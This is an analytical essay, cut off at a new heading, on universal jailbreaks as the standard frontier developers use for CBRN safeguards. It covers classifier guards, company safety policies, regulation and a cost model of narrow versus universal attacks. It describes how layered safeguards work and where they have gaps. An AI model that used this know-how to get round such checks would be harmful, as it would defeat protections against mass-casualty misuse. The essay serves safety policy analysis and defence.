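# Universal jailbreaks as the target of frontier AI deployment safeguards

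## What is a universal jailbreak, and what does it have to do with releasing a model?

In May 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, released Claude Opus 4 with its strictest safeguards yet against people who might use it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help that its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that the new measures did not aim "to defend against non-universal jailbreaks", a large class of attacks.

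The disclaimer follows from how developers decide that a model is safe to release. If a model might have dangerous abilities, they hold it back until they judge its safeguards strong enough. In practice they judge this mainly by how hard it is to find a *universal* jailbreak, a single technique that works on most or all of the dangerous questions in a field. On this view, which people dispute, an occasional dangerous answer that gets past the safeguards matters much less.

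### One opening or the whole game

NIST (2025), the US standards body, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which a system's own user uses prompts to try to get around restrictions on the model's output. The definition does not cover how much the attacker gets.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that must never discuss chess. One user discovers that an odd phrasing gets it to explain the Sicilian Defence, but the same phrasing doesn't work for questions about the Queen's Gambit, rook endgames or even how the knight moves. This is a narrow jailbreak, because it unblocks only one answer or behaviour. Another user finds a phrasing that gets the chatbot to answer any chess question correctly and at length. This is a universal jailbreak, and it lets the user learn to play the game.

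*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper behind the new protections, defines a universal jailbreak more fully as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. If chess were the restricted domain, a trick that worked one time in twenty would not qualify, nor would one that worked on every chess topic but produced only basic information. A technique that meets the definition gives the attacker something close to a model with no safeguards.

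Detail matters because getting past the safeguards can make the model's answers worse. Anthropic therefore uses a narrower term, "highly effective universal jailbreak", for one that also leaves the quality of the answers largely intact. It treats both breadth and quality as matters of degree, so anyone testing for a universal jailbreak has to pick a cut-off.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the category below narrow jailbreaks "minor". Minor jailbreaks only unlock requests that are probably harmless but that the company blocks on purpose as a "safety margin". If the chess-averse company also blocked talk of draughts to be safe, a trick that got its chatbot to discuss draughts would break a rule but reveal nothing about chess. Later that summer, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with four axes: breadth, how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond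 existing tools, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it.

Developers don't expect to eliminate narrow, non-universal jailbreaks. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that every safeguard used in the industry is vulnerable to them, and that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

### What a request passes through

The term "safeguards" covers everything that stands between a user and harmful help, so a jailbreak has to get past several different kinds of defense at once.

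Refusal training is a safeguard inside the model itself. Anthropic trains its models to decline requests for help with weapons of this kind, and did so long before Opus 4. This is a weak barrier on its own. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that many highly effective universal jailbreaks were public and widely known, and that they got around refusal in most AI models of the day.

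Classifier guards are AI systems, separate from the model, that read prompts and answers as they come and block those in a forbidden category. Sharma and colleagues built one guard for the prompt and another for the answer. As the model writes each token (a word or a piece of one), the output guard estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a set level. It blocks many of the common universal jailbreaks, while the input guard catches attempts to evade the output guard. Neither is perfect, and Sharma and colleagues compare the arrangement to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places.

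Anthropic sets out what the guards should allow and block in a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules name permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry and common medications, and prohibited ones, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example prompts and answers for both categories, and Anthropic trains the guards on them. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules and generates new examples. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the guards on Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons.

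Deciding what to block is hard, and too much caution makes a model less useful. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, in June 2026, it blocked Fable from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and retrained guards cut these hand-offs by about 85% in testing that August, though questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered them.

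Some safeguards act only after the model has answered. Anthropic runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past traffic. These offline monitors can't stop a conversation in progress, but they can take more time and use more compute, so they catch things that the live safeguards miss. They also help the company estimate how often the live safeguards fail. Anthropic also enforces its usage policy by restricting a person's access to the model, which affects more than a single answer.

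Some people, such as vaccine researchers, may have good reason to ask for answers that the guards block. Anthropic manually vets organisations with such needs, checking their legitimacy, security and past compliance with its policies, and can then switch off particular guard actions for them. It continues to monitor them and can switch the guards back on. By September 2026 the company had extended this idea to whole products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1.

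These layers make the gap between narrow and universal jailbreaks look wider than the chess example suggests. A narrow jailbreak has to work only once, while someone relying on a universal one has to get past the refusal training and both guards on question after question, from an account whose history the monitors can review. Anthropic argues for concentrating on universal jailbreaks mainly because it expects a real weapons project to need dozens of queries over weeks or months.

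### Capability thresholds

These safeguards use computing power and annoy legitimate users, and they would be pointless on a model too weak to help anyone build a weapon. Developers therefore tie the stronger safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies call for more protection.

Anthropic's threshold for Opus 4 is called CBRN-3. A model reaches it when it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Models below the threshold need only a baseline set of protections called AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2. Once a model reaches it, Anthropic must meet ASL-3, which has one part on misuse by users and another on theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief could run a stolen copy without any safeguards.

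Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows a model to be released in two situations. Either its abilities are far enough below the thresholds that the baseline safeguards are enough, or it has crossed a threshold but the ASL-3 safeguards are in place and a further assessment has confirmed that it doesn't need stricter ones.

Opus 4 fell between these, because Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the CBRN-3 threshold but could not rule it out. The model had scored clearly better than its predecessor on some test tasks related to such weapons, and some outside testers had told the company that it behaved differently in kind from anything they had tried before. Anthropic therefore applied ASL-3 as a precaution and kept the option of withdrawing the protections later. A developer may thus end up applying the stronger safeguards because it can't show that a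 model is below the threshold, a condition that is much easier to meet than proving the model is above it.

The standard the safeguards must meet is harder to define. ASL-3 requires them to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic concluded that it could not put a well-founded number on this, so it adopted a qualitative reading, which was to identify the most likely ways the model could help someone make and use such a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. By Anthropic's account, the most likely way by far was through universal jailbreaks, which almost anyone could find and use when the company made the commitment. A developer can therefore release a model that has crossed the threshold, or might have, if it can argue that universal jailbreaks for that model have become hard to get.

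### Where the word "universal" comes from

The term is older than chatbots, and it once had a mathematical definition. Researchers had known for some years that a tiny, carefully computed change to a photograph could make an image classifier mislabel it. Each change was made to measure for one photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a paper that appeared at a conference in 2017, asked whether one change could do for nearly all of them. They looked for a pattern *v* that meets two conditions when added to an image *x*:

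- ‖*v*‖ ≤ ξ, so the pattern stays within a set size ξ, small enough that people hardly notice it;
- P(*k*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *k*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − δ, so the classifier's label *k* changes on all but a small share δ of images.

Such patterns exist, and they changed the label on 78% to 94% of new images, depending on which of six networks they targeted. They could change each pixel value by at most 10, on images whose largest values average about 250. Many also worked, though less well, on networks other than the one used to compute them.

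Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. Their triggers are short strings of words that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input from a dataset. Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues also explained that universality makes an attack worse because one person can find a trigger and share it with others, who need neither skill nor access to the model's inner workings to use it. Anthropic repeatedly raises the same concern about sharing in its safeguards report six years later.

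One of Wallace and colleagues' experiments already fit the definition poorly. They wanted a trigger that made GPT-2, an early text generator, produce racist text. A fluent model continues whatever the user has written, so they couldn't get the same target sentence every time and had to accept any output with similar content. To check for success, they had to decide what counted as similar, whereas with film reviews they had compared two labels.

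By 2023, attacks were aimed at models trained to refuse forbidden requests. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for strings that would get a model to comply with many such requests and would also work on other models. In early work of this kind, researchers judged whether an attack had succeeded by searching the reply for certain phrases, which was a crude test of whether the reply was harmful.

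*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two things that image attacks had and jailbreaks lack, a size limit and a right answer to check against. (Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.) Image attacks needed a size limit because an attacker could otherwise replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and the label should then change. The right answer was what the picture shows. With jailbreaks, there is no reason to restrict the prompt, because a harmful answer is unwelcome whatever prompt produced it. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, so researchers mostly ask another language model to judge. It can even be unclear what counts as an attack. If a user types out a harmful paragraph and asks the model to repeat it, the model has produced harmful text, but the user has learned nothing.

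Rando and colleagues point out that defending image classifiers against attack remains a largely unsolved problem, even though the attacks are limited and the right answers are clear, so we shouldn't expect faster progress on language models, where the problem is less clearly defined. They also note that automated search used to find the strongest attacks on image classifiers, whereas people often found the strongest attacks on language models when the paper was written. This helps explain why developers began measuring safeguards by the hours of human effort needed to break them.

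It also made paying people a sensible way to look for universal jailbreaks. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) broke the news of Anthropic's scheme on 8 August 2024, and noted that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of an unreleased safeguard system. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. This rule has no equivalent of the size limit ξ, since any prompt is allowed, and it replaces the share of all natural images with a count of answers to questions the developer chose.

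## What do the developers' safety policies and the rules on them require?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a policy that uses the phrase "universal jailbreak" only in connection with the bug bounty, which is one of the baseline protections. The phrase doesn't appear in the ASL-3 standard for more dangerous models. Other large developers also leave it out of the criteria they set for their own safeguards. They promise safeguards that are "robust", "appropriate" or "sufficient", and someone then has to decide what that means for a particular model.

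### Seven criteria and no pass mark

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. To show that a model met the ASL-3 standard for robustness to misuse, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria:

1. Threat modelling: make a compelling case that it had mapped the ways an adversary could misuse the system catastrophically, and revise the map over time.
2. Defense in depth: build a series of layers, each meant to catch attempts that got past the one before.
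3. Red teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards with the developer's consent: show that attackers with realistic access and resources are "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe.
4. Rapid remediation: show that it would find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully helped an adversary.
5. Monitoring: specify in advance what evidence would show that risk was within the accepted range, and review it regularly.
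6. Trusted users: set rules for giving vetted people a version with fewer safeguards, and show that other controls give equivalent assurance.
7. Third-party environments: document how models meet all of this when they run on another company's platform.

The red-teaming criterion comes closest to describing a universal jailbreak, because the word "consistently" excludes occasional successes. In a footnote, though, Anthropic leaves open how many hours the testers should work, how much access they should have and what counts as failing. It says a principled pass mark would depend on other things, such as how quickly the company can respond to a jailbreak. This is reasonable, since a jailbreak that works for an afternoon is less useful than one that works for a year. But it leaves an odd requirement, because Anthropic wrote in the policy's changelog that generally available systems must still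 pass "intensive red-teaming", and the policy doesn't define passing.

If Anthropic could not meet the criteria, it had to restrict the model. It could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking answers or switching to a weaker model in the dangerous field. If those were not enough, it had to withdraw the model until it could meet the standard.

### From "robust" to "significant obstacles"

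In its safeguards report for Opus 4, published the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that "robust" has several reasonable interpretations and explained why it took the word to mean significant obstacles along the most likely paths to a weapon.

It gave no numerical target, arguing that the underlying risk can't be measured. Nobody had established empirically that AI would help individuals build such weapons, and there were no real-world statistics for estimating the chance of a catastrophe or the expected damage. Without knowing how much risk a model adds, a company can't calculate how much of it the safeguards must remove.

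Anthropic also considered and rejected two stricter readings of its policy. One would have required it to guard against every path to harm, including unlikely ones that are much harder to block. The other would have required safeguards that work 100% of the time. Anthropic argued that nothing in the policy requires this much, and that the criteria on remediation and monitoring are written on the assumption that some attacks will get through. It also argued that the policy describes good risk management as "proportional" and "iterative", so a reading whose burdens far exceeded its benefits would contradict the policy's purpose.

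The argument that safeguards need not be perfect is convincing, since a duty to fix jailbreaks promptly would make no sense if none were ever allowed to occur. The argument for covering only the most likely paths is weaker. It relies on Anthropic's own ranking of the threats, and the company admitted that it had no confident view on one threat it left out of its main analysis. In that case, a person gets a good plan from the model in a short exchange and then carries it out alone.

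A middle option is to set a robustness target short of perfection. A developer could promise that a universal jailbreak will take skilled testers at least a set number of hours to find, or stay usable for no more than a set number of days, and neither promise requires statistics on bioterrorism. Anthropic came close to the second when it said it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", or no more than about 36 to 73 days a year. But this was a forecast, and exceeding it would not by itself have breached the standard. Anthropic wrote only that if such jailbreaks turned up far more often, it would very likely notice and could consider costlier fixes.

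An appendix to the report lists the evidence for each of the seven criteria. For threat modelling and third-party environments, the public version says only that the details are internal. Outside readers therefore can't check the map of threats, which the choice of the most likely paths depends on.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The old version committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a collective action problem with this approach: if one careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

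The new policy has two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do and one for what it recommends for the whole industry. The standard for resisting jailbreaks is among the recommendations. Once a model crosses a threshold similar to CBRN-3 but limited to chemical and biological weapons, its developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument will probably require a strong case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking".

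This wording is close to Anthropic's 2025 interpretation of the old standard. It is now part of the policy's text, but as a recommendation that Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee. "Reliably" excludes techniques that work only occasionally, and "sustainably" excludes those that the developer soon fixes. A universal jailbreak that the company blocks within days of its discovery therefore need not mean that the company has failed to meet the recommendation.

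Anthropic's own plan is to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, including classifier guards "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". This promises effort rather than a result, and the standard is a past product. Safeguards that stay the same become less effective as attackers improve. Anthropic acknowledges this in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals that it updated on 19 October 2026. It still aims to be robust to persistent misuse, but writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

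Version 3 sets a higher standard for novel weapons, meaning ones that no one has yet made. It recommends that models be robust enough that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers are unlikely to jailbreak them reliably. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of request, and to give policymakers an account of the most worrying threats. It does not commit to the extra robustness that it recommends to everyone.

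The policy also replaced the safeguards report with a broader document that covers all the company's public models every three to six months. In the first, *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept highly effective universal jailbreaks as its priority and concluded that it met its own recommendation for known weapons, even though fixes for privately reported jailbreaks had taken longer than it hoped. Under version 3, how quickly the company fixes jailbreaks is one consideration in an overall argument rather than a criterion it has to satisfy separately, as it was under version 2.2. Anthropic also reported that it had given less weight to offline monitoring, the slower checks on past traffic, because the results had not been useful enough to act on.

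Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, was below the threshold for novel weapons, and it had not extended its safeguards to cover them. It also wrote that it wasn't clear whether any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm, since blocking everything relevant could hold back useful research in the life sciences.

Anthropic then revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, keeps the February wording of the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic changed the threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3, in May, to track the threat more closely, according to its version history. Under the February version, a model crossed this threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support cause damage far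 beyond that of COVID-19. A model now crosses it if it can stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could do the whole job without recruiting one. The damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The new threshold requires less harm but a much more specific ability, so it is hard to tell whether it is stricter overall.

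### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) requires safeguards once a model reaches "High" capability. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches this level when it gives novices with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made a similar comparison with the online resources of 2023.

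Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. At a higher level, "Critical", the safeguards must also be in place during development.

An appendix suggests kinds of argument that could meet the standard. The robustness argument is that malicious users can't cause the harm because they can't get the necessary ability out of the model, for instance because it refuses and resists jailbreaks. Suggested evidence for this includes bounties, the number of jailbreaks found in earlier deployments, and red teaming that records how much success attackers have for the resources they use. OpenAI may also argue that its monitoring would catch malicious users, or that only trusted people have access.

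Read literally, "cannot" sets a stricter standard than "significant obstacles". But the robustness argument concerns only the ability needed for severe harm, so an occasional answer that doesn't provide that ability does not refute it. This gives OpenAI about as much leeway as "consistently" gives Anthropic. "Sufficiently" has no numerical threshold either.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause in a footnote, so both companies had qualified their promises before Anthropic based its new policy on competition.

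Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses a *Frontier Safety Framework*, which reached its third version in September 2025. The framework's requirements are triggered when a model reaches a "critical capability level". For weapons of this kind, that is roughly the point at which a model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm. Google DeepMind then has to write a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and a governance body within the company has to find it adequate before general release. Anthropic's "strong argument" works in much the same way. Both companies have to persuade the colleagues who make the decision, rather than install a fixed list of controls.

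### xAI, Meta and Amazon

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, is the exception, because it did set a number. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 makes an answer rate of less than 1 in 20 on restricted queries a condition of deployment.

This limit applies to the share of forbidden questions that a model answers in a test, while the others concern how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose xAI tries 1,000 restricted questions and the model answers 30. The 3% rate passes, and it remains correct for the prompts tested even if an outsider then finds a phrasing that gets the model to answer all 1,000. A different model might answer 60 scattered questions and fail, although nobody has found a technique that works on more than one of them.

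An answer rate is easier to check and harder to reinterpret afterwards than a standard such as "sufficiently minimize". But the figure means little unless readers know which questions the testers asked and how hard they tried to get round the refusals. A developer could combine answer rate with testing time by setting a maximum rate for the best technique that skilled testers find in a stated number of hours.

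Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 identifies catastrophic outcomes, then the abilities someone would need to cause them. Meta rates a model's risk as high if the model gives significant uplift towards such an outcome, meaning that it makes people much better at the necessary tasks, but is not enough to bring the outcome about. Meta will not release such a model until safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate". At the time, Meta was publishing the weights of its main models for anyone to download. Anthropic warned in version 2.2 of its policy that red-teaming tests might be impossible to pass when a model's weights are public, since anyone can probably retrain the model to remove its refusals. The difficulty of finding a universal jailbreak is therefore close to irrelevant for such a model.

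Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, also from February 2025, sets the least specific standard. Amazon promises not to release a model without "appropriate safeguards" if it could give a non-expert enough interactive, expert-level instruction to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.

| Developer and policy | Trigger for weapons safeguards | Wording of the bar | Does the bar name universal jailbreaks? |
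|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Significant help to people with basic technical training, or inability to rule it out | "Robust to persistent attempts to misuse" | No; the policy names them only in the baseline bug bounty, and the safeguards report makes them central |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Similar, for chemical and biological weapons only | "Strong argument"; hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent" (a recommendation) | No; the February 2026 risk report does |
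| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "High": meaningful help to novices in making known threats | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | No; reports on individual models do |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Critical capability level for uplift to low- and medium-resourced actors | Safety case showing risk reduced to an acceptable level | No |
| xAI (August 2025) | None for this limit, which applies to deployment in general | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | No; the unit is a rate |
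| Meta (February 2025) | Significant uplift towards a catastrophic outcome | Risk reduced to "moderate" | No |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Expert-level instruction that lets a non-expert make and use a weapon | "Appropriate safeguards" | No |

### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that describes how developers can show they comply. The code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to consider four risks, including CBRN weapons.

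Under the code, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The code gives jailbreaking and hostile fine-tuning as examples of such pressure, but doesn't mention universal jailbreaks or set a pass mark. Each signatory must define and justify its own levels of acceptable risk, leave a margin for error, and go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable by that standard. It must also test how far people can get round its safeguards, and report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

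This means the developer still makes the first interpretation, but someone outside the company reads it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and not make false or misleading statements about doing so. But each company decides how much its framework promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts SB 53 and the EU AI Act among the laws built on policies like Anthropic's. So some of the vagueness of company policies has carried over into the rules.

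### Can a company interpret its own promise?

Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards met the standard. They also decided what the standard meant where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures.

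Anthropic has given reasons for keeping this flexibility. In 2025 it wrote that it was explaining its interpretation for the sake of transparency, and it could have left that section out if it had meant to weaken the standard quietly. In 2026 it added that fixed lists of controls had proved "overly rigid", and that nobody could yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards future models would need. It also acknowledged that one developer's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's, and wrote that the best remedy is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

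The 2025 interpretation is fair, since the policy already contained the word "consistently" and a standard that no safeguard could meet would have been useless. The procedure was weak, however, because Anthropic published its reading of the standard in the same document that announced it had met the standard. Nobody outside the company could object to the reading before Anthropic relied on it, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in concluding that the standard was met. It also changed a related rule that month, when version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the security part of ASL-3 by excluding theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the threats in question did not warrant protection against such people. That may well be right, but the policy binds the company only weakly if the company can change both the rules and their interpretation just before a release.

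A later disclosure shows how much a company can miss when it assesses itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in another risk report, published in August 2026, that the filters had been off for those chats for eleven months, so no one needed a jailbreak to get past them there. Because the filters dated only from May 2025 and the report covered events up to 15 July 2026, the eleven months must have included February 2026, when Anthropic concluded that its safeguards met its own recommendation.

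Version 3 requires outside review of a risk report only when the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Doubts about biological safeguards are therefore not enough on their own. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not do so for the August report, and recommended that it at least do so next time.

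## Why did developers aim at universal jailbreaks rather than single harmful answers?

Anthropic and OpenAI both arrived at universal jailbreaks by asking what an attacker would need from a model, and they gave much the same answer. For biological weapons, the argument goes like this:

1. Making a biological weapon takes weeks to months.
2. In that time a non-expert would need dozens of answers from the model, tailored to the problems that come up.
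3. The safeguards will block each of those answers unless the attacker gets past them.
4. Getting past them separately for every question would take too long or get the attacker caught.
5. So the attacker needs one technique that carries over from question to question and keeps the answers accurate.

If this is right, a developer can remove most of the danger by making universal jailbreaks very hard to get, and can tolerate an occasional dangerous answer.

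Anthropic and OpenAI both state that weapons projects are long, that attackers would need repeated help and that the safeguards aim to block that help. For biology, neither company explains in any detail why many narrow jailbreaks wouldn't serve as well as one universal jailbreak. Anthropic infers the need for a universal jailbreak directly from the attacker's need for "reliable and consistent access". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with a family of models in July, says only that frequent refusals or bans would create "meaningful friction". Supplying the missing explanation takes some arithmetic, and the result depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

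### Anthropic's uplift model and attack model

Anthropic divides its assumptions into an "uplift model", which describes how much help a would-be weapon maker needs, and an "attack model", which describes what a jailbreak must do to provide that help.

Under the uplift model, the most worrying projects last weeks to months, and non-experts can't complete them without "substantial and persistent guidance". Anthropic says this is because the work demands knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has at least one step where people get stuck. The company based this on input from biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte, the research organisation SecureBio and elsewhere, including at a meeting organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It withheld further details so as not to encourage anyone to try.

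The tailoring of the questions matters as much as their number, though Anthropic doesn't develop the point. If an attacker could write down all forty questions on the first day, a jailbreak that worked for one weekend would be enough. But if the thirtieth question depends on what went wrong in the laboratory after the twenty-ninth answer, the attacker needs a jailbreak that still works in the second month, and the developer has had all that time to find and fix it. Anthropic excluded shorter exchanges from its main analysis only provisionally.

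Under the uplift model, an attacker needs a highly effective universal jailbreak, one that produces accurate answers to a broad range of questions. Accuracy matters especially for novices, who can't easily tell which of forty answers contains a mistake.

Anthropic then considers seven ways someone might get this help. It thinks the most important is a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find with a web search. An attacker might also discover a universal jailbreak privately, buy one on the black market, exploit a trusted customer's exemption, steal the model's weights or use a copy that someone else stole. Anthropic considers these other routes unlikely. For example, a privately discovered jailbreak would help only if the attacker found it well before the bounty hunters, red teamers and hobbyists who are also looking for one.

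The seventh way covers any other route to significant help, and Anthropic's example is a series of innocent-looking questions that add up to something dangerous. This category would also cover someone who used a different narrow jailbreak for each question, but Anthropic doesn't discuss that case. It says only that it designed its classifiers to block attempts to get harmful help through harmless-looking questions.

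### OpenAI's weaponization lifecycle

OpenAI reached the same priority by mapping the attacker's project in more detail. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers the first model the company treated as "High" capability in biology. OpenAI worked with outside experts to build a "weaponization lifecycle", the stages through which someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. For each stage, it listed what the attacker would have to do and where a model might help.

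OpenAI calls a step "critical" if failing at it would make an attacker give up or lose a lot of time, several kinds of attacker would have to take it, and AI could play a central part in completing it. A step is "semi-critical" if AI would help with it but some attackers could skip it. The company concluded from this exercise that an attacker would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months, so it made preventing universal jailbreaks "the core area of focus".

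The resulting threat model has two pathways:

- **Novices:** the model helps people without the relevant training to acquire, create or deploy known biological threats. This is the danger that defines OpenAI's "High" threshold.
- **Experts:** the model directly helps trained people to create, modify and deploy known threats. The threshold doesn't require OpenAI to cover this pathway, but the specialists raised it as a concern and the company addressed it before release.

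OpenAI kept both pathways when it released GPT-5, but the argument for targeting universal jailbreaks applies better to novices than to experts. A trained virologist would presumably have fewer questions and could recognise a wrong answer, so a few narrow jailbreaks might help them considerably. OpenAI draws the same conclusion for both groups without estimating how many answers either would need; the figure of "dozens" comes from Anthropic.

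The agreement between the two companies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because SecureBio advised both of them, so they didn't reach their conclusions independently. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that its lifecycle "indicates" a need for persistent probing, but in the GPT-5.6 card it says "we hypothesize" that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. "Hypothesize" is more accurate, because the people making this judgement are well informed but have had few chances to observe such a project.

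### What forty narrow jailbreaks would cost

If an attacker needs *N* answers and each one requires a separate jailbreak that takes *s* hours to find, the whole set takes *N* × *s* hours. A universal jailbreak takes *U* hours to find and *a* hours to adapt to each question, so the same set takes *U* + *N* × *a* hours.

The figures below are illustrative, and neither company has published this calculation. They assume 40 questions, 5 hours for each narrow jailbreak and 50 hours to find a universal one.

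| What the attacker does | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a separate jailbreak for every question | 40 × 5 | 200 |
| Finds a universal jailbreak that adapts easily | 50 + 40 × 0.5 | 70 |
| Finds a universal jailbreak that adapts with difficulty | 50 + 40 × 3 | 170 |
| Uses someone else's universal jailbreak that adapts easily | 40 × 0.5 | 20 |

Some of these numbers have a loose basis in testing. In a public challenge on an earlier set of classifiers, which covered chemical questions, Anthropic found that successful testers took 50 hours on average to get all eight answers, and at least three hours to get the last one. The 5 hours for a narrow jailbreak is a guess. OpenAI counted about 8.2 hours of work per reported jailbreak in one test of GPT-5, though very few of the reports contained anything useful for making a weapon.

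How much effort a universal jailbreak saves depends heavily on how long it takes to adapt to each new question. At half an hour per question, it saves the attacker almost two thirds of the effort, but at three hours it saves only 15%. Above 3 hours and 45 minutes, the attacker would do better to start from scratch on every question. OpenAI defines universal jailbreaks as those that work on many requests "without needing to be redesigned for each request", which puts the adaptation time close to zero, but the testers in Anthropic's challenge had to do much more work for each question.

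The number of questions matters just as much. If adaptation is easy, a universal jailbreak takes less total time for 12 or more questions. If adaptation is difficult, the two approaches take the same time at 25 questions. Someone who wants a single answer would spend 5 hours on a narrow jailbreak and more than 50 on a universal one. The case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks therefore relies on the claim that attackers need dozens of answers, and it is much weaker if they need only a handful.

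The time an attacker would need isn't enough on its own to justify treating narrow jailbreaks as a minor problem. Even the worst case in the table, 200 hours, is only five weeks of full-time work, and the argument already assumes an attacker who will spend months on the project.

A better justification is that attackers can share universal jailbreaks, a concern Wallace and colleagues already had about their triggers. With a published universal jailbreak, an attacker who has a science degree but no talent for jailbreaking goes from 200 hours of difficult work to 20 hours of fairly routine work. People can share narrow jailbreaks too, but a published one helps only if it unblocks the question the attacker has at the time. This fits Anthropic's decision to rank publicly known universal jailbreaks above privately discovered ones, although the company bases its argument on how easily people can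 find them and doesn't compare the work attackers would have to do.

### The chance of going unnoticed

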